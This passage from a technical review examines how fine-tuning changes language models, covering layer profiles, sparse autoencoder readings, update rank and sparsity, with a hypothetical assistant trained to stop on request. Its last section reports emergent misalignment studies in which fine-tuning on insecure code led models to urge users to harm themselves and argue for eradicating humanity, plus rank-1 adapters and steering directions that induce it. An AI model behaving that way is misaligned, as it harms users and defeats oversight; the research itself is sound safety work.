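4. Multiply the layer's step by 0.001 · ‖W‖ / ‖ΔW‖, so that the layer moves by exactly 0.1% of its own norm.
5. Repeat until training ends, then draw the activation profile as before.

Suppose an early and a late layer both have weights of norm 50, and the optimiser moves the early layer by 0.01 and the late one by 0.1. The control rescales both steps to 0.05, multiplying the early one by five and halving the late one, without changing their directions. If larger late updates fully explain the slope, it should then vanish.

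Billa applied the control to five small models, each trained on four objectives. The slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 cases for the three models with sequential blocks, where the feed-forward part of a layer receives the output of the attention part. It stayed clearly positive in only two of eight cases for the two models with parallel blocks, where both parts receive the same residual stream. But this distinction did not hold in larger models. The table gives the slopes for next-token prediction, the objective closest to supervised fine-tuning.

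| Model | Block type | Slope in standard training | Slope with equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| OPT-1.3B | Sequential | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160M | Parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Parallel | 0.174 | 0.265 |

The slope disappeared in the small parallel model but remained in the small sequential one. It also remained in both models with over a billion parameters, and was steeper in the parallel one. With only one model for each combination of size and architecture, there is little basis for a general rule about architecture. Still, the results show that unequal step sizes can't explain every late peak, though accumulation along the residual stream could explain some of what remains.

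The control also changes more than the balance between layers. Billa chose the 0.1% ratio to keep the total movement close to that of standard training, but the equal-step runs moved the activations much further. In Pythia-160M, the distance rose from 0.088 to 0.956 at 40% depth and from 0.278 to 0.479 at the last layer. The slope therefore disappeared in a model whose early and middle layers had been heavily disturbed, not in an ordinary fine-tune with only the optimiser's bias removed. Billa makes a related point about contrastive objectives, which train a model to give matching texts similar representations. In models that predict the next token, these objectives produce almost no gradient in the early layers, so the control amplifies steps that are mostly noise.

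All the runs used Wikipedia text, and none involved instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback. The control is worth using to study a trained behaviour such as deference, but the slopes may not apply there.

### Reading activations through a sparse autoencoder

Distances between activations show how far a model's internal state moved, but not what the movement means. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder for this. It is a small separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. These entries are called features, and many of them respond to something a person can name, such as legal disclaimers or Python code. In a basic version, the encoder and decoder are

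c = ReLU(Mx + b)  and  x̂ = Mᵀc

Here x is the activation vector, c lists how strongly each feature is active, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α · Σ|c|. The first term penalises the difference between x and its reconstruction x̂, and the second keeps most features at zero.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, applied this tool to Gemma 3 1B, a 26-layer model that had already been instruction-tuned. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies on logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. The first three runs used 2,000 examples each and the last only 50. Google had released autoencoders trained on the original model. Chopra froze these and fed them activations from before and after fine-tuning. The table gives the cosine similarity between the two at the end of training,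 using the largest dictionary (262,144 features).

| Fine-tuning task | Raw, layer 7 | Raw, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusal | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

Raw similarity never fell below 0.96, while feature similarity fell as low as 0.557. Chopra concludes that the raw activations look stable even though their meaning has changed substantially.

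High raw similarity is weak evidence of stability, because a large component that fine-tuning leaves alone can keep the similarity high while the rest of the vector changes. For example, if two vectors share a component of length 10 and their remaining components have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, their cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) showed that a few dimensions can dominate the cosine similarity between activation vectors. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction held 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models.

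### How much would any small disturbance change?

The low feature similarity is harder to interpret. The autoencoder learned to describe the precursor's activations, so it may fit those of any altered model less well. A small change in activation can also switch a feature off, because Google's autoencoders set a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. If the threshold is 1.00, a fall from 1.02 to 0.99 is enough. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) studied a related type of autoencoder, which keeps only the strongest features, and found that features close to the cutoff drop out even when a text is reworded without changing its meaning.

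A few such switches can lower the similarity considerably. Suppose eleven equally strong features are active for a token. If two switch off and two others switch on, the cosine similarity is 9/11, or 0.82. If five are replaced, it is 6/11, or 0.55, about the lowest value in the table.

Chopra did not measure the effect of a disturbance without training. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) provides an approximate baseline using a related model, Gemma-2-2B. Duan rounded the weights to fewer bits and read the activations at layer 12 through a frozen autoencoder. A feature counted as surviving if its activity across tokens correlated above 0.9 with its activity in the original model. At 7 bits, 18.7% of active features failed this test, even though the model predicted text slightly better than before. At 6 bits, only 51.3% survived, even though the rounded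 weights had an average cosine similarity of 0.999 with the originals. Most of the rest had become less exact, and none had a correlation below 0.5.

Rounding a model's weights teaches it nothing, so a large drop in feature similarity doesn't by itself show that a model has learned new meanings. But Duan's figures can't simply be subtracted from Chopra's, because Duan correlated each feature across tokens, whereas Chopra compared all features at each token. Rounding to 6 bits may also disturb the weights more than a short fine-tune does.

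In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) also disturbed a model without training it, in this case Gemma 3 1B itself. They set its smallest weights to zero and used Google's autoencoder to read layer 12. Removing 20% of the weights reduced the average number of active features per token from 11.4 to 10.2, and removing half reduced it to 4.5. With half removed, the model could no longer predict text, yet the autoencoder still reconstructed 92.3% of the variance in its activations. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that a model still works normally. One reason may be the dominant direction that Delisle and Tan describe, because an autoencoder can score well by reproducing that direction alone.

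A proper test of Chopra's inference would add random noise to the precursor's activations at each layer, adjusted until the raw similarity equals that of the fine-tuned model. If feature similarity then falls to about 0.56 at layer 22, the size of the disturbance is enough to explain the drop in the logical inference run. Each layer needs its own test because Chopra used a different autoencoder at each, and one may be more sensitive than another, which could partly explain the steep fall between layers 7 and 22.

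Random noise is still a weak baseline, because real training moves activations in structured directions. Altaf used matched controls for the same problem in weight updates. The equivalent here is to run a matched control through the same dictionary and count only the drop beyond the control's.

Other work suggests caution about feature-level readings. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained harmless quirks into the same Gemma model and into OLMo2 1B, then tried to detect them with several methods that examine a model's internals. They found "little valid signal from SAEs" (sparse autoencoders) and left these out of their main results. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) showed that the features an autoencoder learns depend on its random seed. A claim that fine-tuning changed a particular named feature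 is therefore more convincing if it holds across several autoencoders.

### Does safety training change earlier layers?

Chopra also reports that safety training, unlike the other tasks, concentrates its change in early layers. To measure this, Chopra moved the original activations along a main direction of the fine-tuning change and counted the features that "flipped", or switched on or off. In the refusal run, 30 features flipped at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. The counts at the same layers were 10 and 20 for mathematics, 10 and 10 for logical inference, and 10 and 50 for tool calling.

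Those numbers come from how Chopra selected the features. For each direction that caused unusually many flips, Chopra listed the ten features that flipped most often. The refusal run had three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, which gives 30 and 10. The other counts are also ten times the number of directions. A layer with one such direction would count as 10 even if thousands of its features flipped.

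The similarity measurements don't suggest that refusal training mainly changes early layers. Feature similarity at layer 7 was 0.898 after refusal training, slightly higher than after training on the same number of mathematics or logical inference examples, so refusal training changed layer 7 slightly less. It changed layer 22 much more than layer 7. The precursor model had already been instruction-tuned, so the run may show how a model changes with more practice at refusing rather than how it first learns to refuse.

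### Choosing the norm, the prompts and the baseline

The absolute norm of a weight update, ‖ΔW‖, measures its size, and the relative norm, ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖, measures its size relative to the layer's weights. If two layers both change by 1 but their weights have norms of 50 and 200, the relative changes are 2% and 0.5%. Relative norms are better for comparing layers, but reporting both shows whether the shape of the profile across layers depends on the choice of norm. The profile should also include the feed-forward matrices, which Zhao and colleagues left out. Spectral measures, which describe the pattern of an update rather than its size, need separate treatment.

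Activation profiles also depend on the prompts. Billa repeated one set of measurements on BERT-base, using Wikipedia sentences instead of mathematical and relational inputs. The training objectives kept the same order, but the slope for BERT's original objective fell from 0.265 to 0.207. Averaging over tokens is a bigger risk when measuring deference. If the deferential assistant differs from its precursor only at ten tokens after a stop request, those are 0.2% of the tokens in a 5,000-token session, and the average will hardly change. Developers should measure those tokens separately and compare the results with those for ordinary steps and for similar messages from people who have no authority to stop the agent.

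The matched control must use the same training method as the model under study. *NormTune* (2026) found that on reasoning-heavy tasks, parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA changed the weights much less than full fine-tuning, especially in early layers. Comparing a LoRA fine-tune with a fully fine-tuned control could therefore make a behaviour seem to belong to the late layers only because the training methods differ.

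### Movement and cause

Even a well-controlled profile shows only where weights or activations moved. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) trained small, selected sets of parameters in Qwen2.5 models to solve math problems. Most of the selected parameters were in the lower half of the network, but the models' predictions, read from the residual stream after each layer, changed most in the late layers. When it trained randomly chosen parameters instead, the weights moved by a similar amount but the predictions hardly changed.

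Zhao and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they restricted LoRA training to one part of the network at a time. Late layers change most in ordinary fine-tuning, but training only the last fifth of OLMo2-1B gave 13.5% accuracy on school mathematics, compared with 19% for training all layers. In OLMo2-7B, training a single inner fifth reached 37.5%, compared with 28% for all layers. These results show that the size of a layer's change is a poor guide to its importance. They also show where an added update is most useful, though ordinary fine-tuning may store a behaviour elsewhere.

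Features have the same problem. Borobia and colleagues removed features one at a time and found that those that had survived pruning best mattered about as much to the model's output as those that had survived worst. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) used a more direct test. After fine-tuning a Qwen model on mathematics, it set the features that had shifted most to zero and measured the effect on accuracy. To show that the shift matters, such a test also needs a comparison with equally active features that did not shift.

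Suppose the deferential assistant's profile peaks in the last few layers. Training may have added an output gate there, so that the model assesses a stop request as before but now complies. Or it may have slightly changed how an early layer represents the operator's authority, with an effect that grows through the later layers. Both would produce the same peak, so developers would have to swap layers or activations between the two checkpoints to tell them apart.

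## How large, concentrated and sparse is the weight update?

A layer profile records how much each weight matrix changed, but not the pattern of the change. Two updates of the same size can differ in whether they push a layer's output mainly in one direction or in thousands, and in whether they change every weight or leave most of them alone. Researchers have taken both low rank (few directions) and sparsity (few changed weights) as signs that fine-tuning makes a small, contained change. Both depend heavily on how they are measured, and sparsity also depends on the number format used to store the weights.

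### Counting the directions in an update

Linear algebra splits any weight update into a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ_r u_r v_rᵀ

Each part responds to one direction of the input, v_i, and adds to the output along one direction, u_i. The singular value σ_i is the strength of that part, and σ₁ is the largest. The number of parts, r, equals the smaller dimension of the matrix. The squared singular values add up to the squared Frobenius norm of the update, called its energy. The share of the energy in part i is p_i = σ_i² / Σσ².

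The rank of a matrix is the number of its singular values above zero. After full fine-tuning, nearly all of the weight update's singular values are above zero, so researchers use less strict measures of rank. Altaf compares five, and the table shows their values for a matrix with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1.

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | Number of singular values that are at least 1% of the largest | 100 |
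| Entropy effective rank | exp(−Σ q_i ln q_i), where q_i = σ_i / Σσ | 88 |
| 90% energy rank | Smallest number of directions that together hold 90% of the energy | 81 |
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σ p_i² | 3.9 |
| Stable rank | Σσ² / σ₁², which equals 1 / p₁ | 2.0 |

The total energy is 100 + 99 = 199. The strongest direction holds 100 of this, just over half, so the stable rank is 199/100 = 1.99. Reaching 90% of the energy, or 179.1, takes the strongest direction and 80 of the others. The threshold count is 100 with a cutoff of 1%, but would be 1 with a cutoff of 11%. If all the singular values were equal, the 90% energy rank would be 90 and every other measure would be 100.

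The matrix has a hundred directions, and one of them dominates. The same update could therefore appear spread out in a paper that reports only the threshold count and concentrated in a paper that reports only the stable rank.

### Low-rank training and full fine-tuning

Interest in the rank of updates goes back to work on intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of adjustable parameters that is enough to fine-tune a model when training can move the weights only within a random subspace. Aghajanyan and colleagues showed in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2021) that a small subspace can be enough. Altaf recounts that this is the idea behind LoRA. But a low intrinsic dimension shows only that a restricted update can work, and unrestricted training may still produce a quite different update.

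The spectrum of an update, meaning its list of singular values, depends on the training method, whatever behaviour the developers were trying to teach. According to Altaf, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) reported that updates from full fine-tuning need a rank 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA ranks to hold 90% of their energy. *LoRA vs Full Fine-Tuning* (Shuttleworth et al., 2025) compared the singular vectors of the complete weight matrices and found that LoRA introduces new dominant directions that full fine-tuning does not.

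Biderman and colleagues also found that the spectrum of a fully fine-tuned matrix looks like that of the pretrained matrix with weak random noise added, which would suggest that full fine-tuning leaves no particular structure in the weights. Altaf had the same impression at first, then tested it on the updates themselves.

### Comparing an update with noise

A rank measure means little without its value for a matrix that has no structure. For a random matrix with m rows and n columns, the stable rank is close to

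mn / (√m + √n)²

For a square matrix this is a quarter of the maximum rank. Pure noise would also give a stable rank of 25%, so that figure alone is not evidence of concentration. Altaf used the difference between two random initialisations of the same model as a baseline for the fine-tuning runs.

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B as fractions of the maximum rank, averaged over its attention and feed-forward matrices. Altaf started the preference runs from the instruction-tuned model and measured their updates relative to that model.

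| Matrix | Threshold count | Entropy effective rank | 90% energy rank | Participation ratio | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update from instructions | 0.973 | 0.816 | 0.541 | 0.381 | 0.097 |
| Update from Wikipedia | 0.972 | 0.810 | 0.531 | 0.365 | 0.093 |
| Update from Python code | 0.975 | 0.817 | 0.543 | 0.374 | 0.094 |
| Update from scrambled Wikipedia | 0.941 | 0.745 | 0.440 | 0.202 | 0.042 |
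| Update from real preferences | 0.966 | 0.810 | 0.536 | 0.295 | 0.053 |
| Update from half-swapped preferences | 0.967 | 0.811 | 0.537 | 0.304 | 0.055 |
| Random noise | 0.996 | 0.928 | 0.716 | 0.754 | 0.436 |
| Pretrained weights | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.590 | 0.537 | 0.178 |

The instruction update's rank falls further below that of noise as the measures give more weight to the strongest directions. By the threshold count, the update has 97% of full rank, which is only 2% below noise. It is about 12% below noise on entropy effective rank, 25% on the 90% energy rank, 50% on the participation ratio and 78% on stable rank.

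The update's strongest direction holds 4.2% of the energy, compared with 0.6% in noise, and the singular values decline slowly below the top. The update is both concentrated and high rank, because it has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones that holds most of the energy.

However, noise is a weak baseline. The pretrained weights also fall well below it, with a stable rank of 0.178, and most updates are even more concentrated. Altaf needed the matched controls to test whether this concentration is related to alignment.

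### Instructions, scrambled text and swapped preferences

On Qwen, the stable ranks after training on instructions, Wikipedia and code differed by less than 0.005. On SmolLM2-360M, the data had a measurable effect. The stable rank was 0.020 for Wikipedia, 0.025 for instructions and 0.034 for code, and a second run with another seed changed each figure by at most 0.0003. But the value for instructions lies between those for the two controls, Wikipedia and code. Training on code for as many steps as on instructions raised the code value to 0.042, further from the value for instructions.

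The scrambled-text updates were the most concentrated, with a single direction holding 9% of the energy on Qwen and 21% on SmolLM2. A model can learn little from such text beyond how often words occur. Altaf tested whether the update mainly pushes the model towards frequent words, but the instruction and code updates did this too, so the concentration remains unexplained. Even so, it shows that a low stable rank is not evidence that a model has learned something simple and well defined.

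The size of an update is also a poor guide to its content. Training on the scrambled text moved Qwen's weights slightly further than training on the instructions did, with a Frobenius norm of 12.3 against 10.4. The first code run had a norm of 6.3, which rose to 10.1 when Altaf matched the number of steps. Size seems to depend largely on how long and how fast the model trains.

In the preference runs, the model trained on real preferences chose the better answer in 65% of about 190 held-out pairs. The control, trained with the better and worse answers swapped in half its pairs, chose it in 51%, which is about chance. But the two updates had the same size and almost the same stable rank, 0.053 and 0.055. At this strength of training, learning the preferences had almost no effect on the shape of the update's spectrum.

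The updates differ in direction. Altaf treated each update as one long list of numbers and computed the cosine similarity between runs. Two runs on real preferences with different seeds had a similarity of 0.084, while the second run and the swapped control had one of 0.001. Shared data may explain some of that difference, because the two real runs had 16% of their training pairs in common and the swapped labels would make the same pairs cancel out. The experiment also used only one small model and one swapped run. Still, cosine similarity, which keeps the sign of every change, showed a difference that none of the five rank measures detected.

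### Released models

Released assistants go through longer and more varied training than these small runs. Altaf examined thirteen pairs of released checkpoints with up to 8 billion parameters, including ordinary instruct models, the successive training stages of OLMo 2 1B, and models specialised in mathematics or code. For every pair, the threshold count was between 91% and 99% of full rank, and the stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise.

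Specialist training did not consistently make the update more or less concentrated. Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B's update was more concentrated than that of the instruct model from the same base (0.194 against 0.280), but Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's was much less concentrated than its instruct counterpart's (0.200 against 0.051). The amount of training also differed greatly. The seven instruct models' updates were 1% to 13% as large as the weights they changed, while the specialists' updates were about as large as the weights or larger.

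In OLMo 2, nearly all of the change came from supervised fine-tuning, whose update was 9.8% as large as the weights. The later preference and reinforcement learning stages each changed the weights by less than 0.5%. Their updates had stable ranks of only 0.012 and 0.013, but much of what was measured may be rounding error, so Altaf drew no conclusion about preference training from these two stages.

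### Does an unchanged rank mean that post-training is superficial?

According to Altaf, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy effective rank of each complete weight matrix W, rather than of the update, in base and instruct versions of Llama and Qwen3 models for *Timber*. It was about 85% of full rank before post-training and almost the same afterwards, which they took as a sign that post-training is superficial.

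Altaf reproduced the measurement on Qwen3-0.6B, where post-training changed the effective rank by only 0.13%. Altaf then replaced the update to each matrix with a random one of the same size. The effective rank changed by only 0.5%, but accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, fell from 59.5% to about 5%. Some of the damaged model's answers hit the length limit, but even among those that finished, only 7% to 8% were correct, compared with 63% for the undamaged model.

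Adding ΔW to W can change each singular value by no more than the largest singular value of ΔW. If the update is small compared with the weights, the large singular values of W can hardly change, however much the update changes the model's behaviour. The small ones can change more in relative terms, so Altaf tested effective rank directly. The real update changed it less than the random update did, so the real update has some structure. But effective rank stays almost constant whether an update produces a working assistant or ruins the model, so it can't show whether post-training is superficial or deep.

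Wu and colleagues also proposed an edit that uses the update's effective rank as a cutoff, keeping the directions above it and shrinking those below it, typically to a fifth of their strength. On Qwen3-0.6B, the directions above the cutoff hold 98.9% of the update's energy, so the edit changes very little. Altaf found no measurable effect on GSM8K. Wu and colleagues had reported a 5.1-point gain for this model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but Altaf found a change of less than one point, with an uncertainty of about three points. Multiplying the whole update by about 0.75 raised GSM8K accuracy by 3.4 points, more than any edit that targeted the weak directions.

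### Sparse updates after reinforcement learning

Sparsity is the share of individual weights that training leaves unchanged, whereas rank concerns the directions of the update. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released checkpoints and counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. By this measure, 68.5% to 96% of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning or preference training, but only 6% to 15% were unchanged after supervised fine-tuning.

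The changed weights were spread across many layers, and the updates had 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. An update can be both sparse and full-rank. For example, a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with non-zero entries all along the diagonal and zeros everywhere else is 99.9% zeros but has a rank of 1,000.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training with every weight frozen except those that had changed the first time. With DPO, 94.0% of the resulting weights matched those from ordinary training, and the model averaged slightly higher on the tests (41.9 against 40.3). When two runs used different seeds, about 60% of the weights changed in one had also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance.

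They attributed the sparsity mainly to training on text that was already likely under the model, such as its own responses. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only 6.8% unchanged. If this explanation were right, sparsity might indicate how far training had to push the model from its existing behaviour, but later work points to a more mundane cause.

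### How rounding makes updates look sparse

Developers usually run and store language models in bf16, a number format with only 8 significant bits. The gaps between neighbouring bf16 numbers are large compared with the weight changes in a reinforcement learning step. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, calculate that a weight w keeps its stored value unless it changes by roughly |w|/256.

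For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008. With the common Adam optimiser, a typical step is about as large as the learning rate, which was 0.0000005 in the DPO run of Mukherjee and colleagues. The weight would need around 156 steps in the same direction before its stored value changed. If the trainer keeps a second, more precise copy of the weights, small steps can build up there until they cross the threshold. If it keeps only the bf16 copy, each of these steps is lost.

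Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, yet about 99% of the bf16 values stayed the same. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured the same run of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in several formats:

| Number format | Share of weights that changed in one update |
|---|---|
| FP32 (32 bits) | 99.5% |
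| FP16 (16 bits, finer steps than bf16) | 2.4% |
| bf16 (16 bits) | 0.6% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 0.07% |

These figures cover single updates, and more weights change over a complete training run. But low numerical precision can still make the total update sparse. When *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) repeated its training in FP32, the models performed identically and the sparsity disappeared.

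The fixed tolerance of 0.00001 causes a further error, because the spacing of bf16 numbers grows with their size. Around 0.0005, neighbouring values are only about 0.000004 apart, so a weight can move by two steps and still count as unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues test stricter tolerances in an appendix. Under the strictest, sparsity fell from 96.0% to 71.8% for one model and from 80.8% to 52.5% for another, but hardly changed for a third.

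Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, instead counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored bf16 value was exactly the same. In a newer set of models, 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. So the two kinds of training still differ under this better count.

### Learning rate and sensitive weights

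Much of the contrast may come from the learning rate. Miahi and Belilovsky found that reinforcement learning became unstable at rates above about 0.000005, so developers tend to use lower rates than in supervised fine-tuning. At lower rates, rounding erases more of the weight changes.

In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) separated the effect of the learning rate from that of the text's source. They trained small Llama models to imitate larger ones, using either the small model's own responses or the larger model's. At a learning rate of 0.00001, 85% to 90% of the weights stayed within a small tolerance of their old values, compared with 52% to 60% at 0.00005. Training on the model's own responses never gave a sparser update than the matched run on the larger model's responses. This counts against the explanation Mukherjee and colleagues proposed,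 although imitation training differs from reinforcement learning and the student models had only about a billion parameters.

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding only reveals a deeper bias in which weights change. Five runs from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms, changed overlapping sets of weights. In one layer's query matrices, 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. When Zhu and colleagues rotated or rearranged a layer's matrices without changing the model's function, the overlap in that layer fell to chance. They conclude that the pretrained model's structure steers the updates.

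However, rounding could produce some of the same pattern. Small weights need smaller updates to change after rounding, so any two runs from the same model will tend to show changes in the same small weights. Zhu and colleagues found that small weights changed more often than expected by chance. Rotating a matrix also changes which of its weights are small, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of the model's structure and weight size.

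There is better evidence for a real concentration in the gradients. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, measured how sensitive a model's own responses are to each weight. For weight i, the sensitivity F_i is the average squared derivative of the log-probability of a response that the model generates itself:

F_i = E[ (∂ log π(y|x) / ∂θ_i)² ]

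Here π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x, and θ_i is the weight. They prove that the expected gradient g_i obeys

|g_i| ≤ (scale of the training signal) × √F_i

A reward of moderate size cannot produce a large gradient for a weight if small changes to that weight hardly affect what the model writes. In a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the most sensitive 1% of weights included 47% of the 1% with the largest gradients. Training only the most sensitive 0.1% of weights gave 85% of the improvement that full training gave on a mathematics benchmark, and training the most sensitive 5% gave 99%.

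But F_i depends only on the precursor and the prompts, and the researchers computed it before training began. The location of the useful weights is therefore evidence about the precursor, and much weaker evidence about what it learned from the reward. Training two quite different behaviours could change largely the same weights.

### Four checks before interpreting an update

These results suggest an order of work, since an error at an early step makes the later comparisons meaningless.

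1. **Shared lineage.** Compute the cosine similarity between the weights of the two checkpoints. Altaf found at least 0.99 for all seven pairs of base and instruct models. The heavily trained specialists had values from 0.20 to 0.60, so a moderate value can be genuine, but a value near zero means that one checkpoint probably does not descend from the other. The spectrum is no substitute for this check. The difference between the two unrelated OLMo checkpoints had a stable rank of 0.077, almost the same as the 0.080 of the real update.
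2. **Numerical precision.** Find out which number format the developers used for training and for storage, and count the entries of ΔW that are exactly zero. In Altaf's first runs, which kept the weights in bf16, 77% to 98% of them never changed. The later runs kept them in FP32, and at most about one in 100,000 stayed the same. For released bf16 models, Altaf also simulated the rounding error and counted how many directions of the update were stronger than rounding alone could produce. For most pairs this was over 90%, but for the last two stages of OLMo 2 it was 13% and 3%.
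3. **Noise baseline.** Compute the same measure on random matrices of the same shapes. For a measure of the complete weights, add a random update of the same size to the precursor and see whether the measure moves any less.
4. **Matched control.** Compute the measure on a matched control too, making sure that its learning rate, number format and optimiser are the same. The optimiser matters because it can also affect sparsity. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports highly sparse updates when reinforcement learning uses plain gradient descent instead of Adam.

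Sparsity also needs a measure that depends less on the number format, such as the share of the update's squared norm that comes from its largest entries. In Gaussian noise, the largest 1% of entries account for about 8% of the squared norm. If the largest 1% account for far more than that in an update measured in FP32, and for more than in its matched control, the change is concentrated in a small set of weights.

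### What rank and sparsity say about depth

Neither rank nor sparsity shows whether a behavioural change is shallow or deep. Training on scrambled text gives a concentrated update, a low learning rate gives a sparse one, and low-rank updates can have broad effects on behaviour. Size is a weak indicator too. Shenfeld and colleagues studied how much a small image classifier forgets of its earlier tasks. Three measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting, while the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, explained 96%.

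These measures are more informative when combined with an edit to the model. Suppose the deferential assistant's update has a few strong directions. Its developers can keep only the top ten directions in each matrix, add this reduced update to the precursor and test whether the assistant still stops on request. That would show how many directions the behaviour needs, which the spectrum alone does not. In *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026), the leading directions retained most of the gains in models that learned reasoning from a larger model's feedback on their own responses. The developers should also test the complete update scaled down to the size of the reduced one, because scaling had a larger effect than choosing directions in Altaf's experiments.

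They can also test whether training for deference changes the weights in a consistent direction. They would train two deferential models, with different seeds and different sessions, and two matched controls. If the two deferential updates have a clearly higher cosine similarity with each other than with the control updates, the content of the training has had a consistent effect on the weights, though this would not show why the assistant stops.

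## Small weight updates that change a model's whole character

A single rank-1 adapter, which has the lowest possible rank, can make a model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to the adapter's training data. This is an example of emergent misalignment, the strongest counterexample to the idea that a low-rank update makes only a shallow change.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026), which reuses this dataset, describes ordinary requests whose answers contain security flaws without acknowledging them. The fine-tuned model then answered eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), its responses to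 unrelated prompts included telling users to electrocute themselves and arguing for the eradication of humanity.

In most of this research, a second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50. Drake and Eberstadt report the original results as roughly 20% misaligned answers for GPT-4o, about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Some papers calculate the misalignment rate among coherent answers only, and others among all answers. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the Qwen recipe, the rate was 6.6% among coherent answers and 4.8% among all answers.

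A misalignment rate of a few per cent is hard to interpret without a matched control. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misalignment, reports that a model fine-tuned on unusual aesthetic preferences, with no malicious content, gave 54 misaligned answers out of 918 coherent ones (5.9%). In Drake and Eberstadt's replication, the control trained on secure code gave no misaligned answers out of 400.

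The overall rate also doesn't show what kind of misbehaviour the model has learned. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and hostility to humans. Models with nearly the same overall rate could have very different rates of the individual behaviours.

### What a rank-1 update can do

In a rank-1 adapter, LoRA's two matrices shrink to one column b and one row a, so the layer's output for an input x changes by

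ΔW·x = (a · x) b

The update can push the output only along b, whatever the input, and a determines how strongly. That leaves little room for separate instructions about money, health and marriage. If the update changes the answers on all these subjects, the later layers must already turn a push along b into a different kind of text.

Turner and colleagues looked for the simplest setting that still produces emergent misalignment. They found the effect in models with only 0.5 billion parameters, and with a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They also found that models with as few as 14 billion parameters could give 40% misaligned answers while staying 99% coherent, so the effect is not just incoherent output from a damaged model.

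*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the rank-1 result by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. Like the earlier work, the researchers set the adapter's scaling factor to 256, so a rank-1 update need not be weak. They saw no strong effect on a benchmark of harmful requests, because the model had started to give harmful answers to harmless questions, which is different from ceasing to refuse harmful requests. They also found no consistent link between misaligned behaviour and the sudden rotation of the adapter's vectors that Turner and colleagues had described.

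Soligo and colleagues (2025) subtracted the average activations of a rank-1 fine-tune of the same Qwen model on aligned answers from its average activations on misaligned answers. Adding this direction to the original model's activations made that model misaligned. Removing it from the fine-tuned model's activations made the answers more aligned, as did removing it from two other fine-tunes of the same parent.

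### A character learned in pre-training

Wang and colleagues investigated what such directions represent. They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations for pre-training text, then used it to compare the model before and after fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice:

1. Measure how active each of the 2.1 million features is on 44 test questions, before and after fine-tuning.
2. Keep the 1,000 features whose activity rose most.
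3. Steer the original model with each one, by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations. Keep the ten that cause the most misalignment while at most 10% of answers become incoherent.
4. Subtract these ten from the misaligned models and check that misalignment falls.
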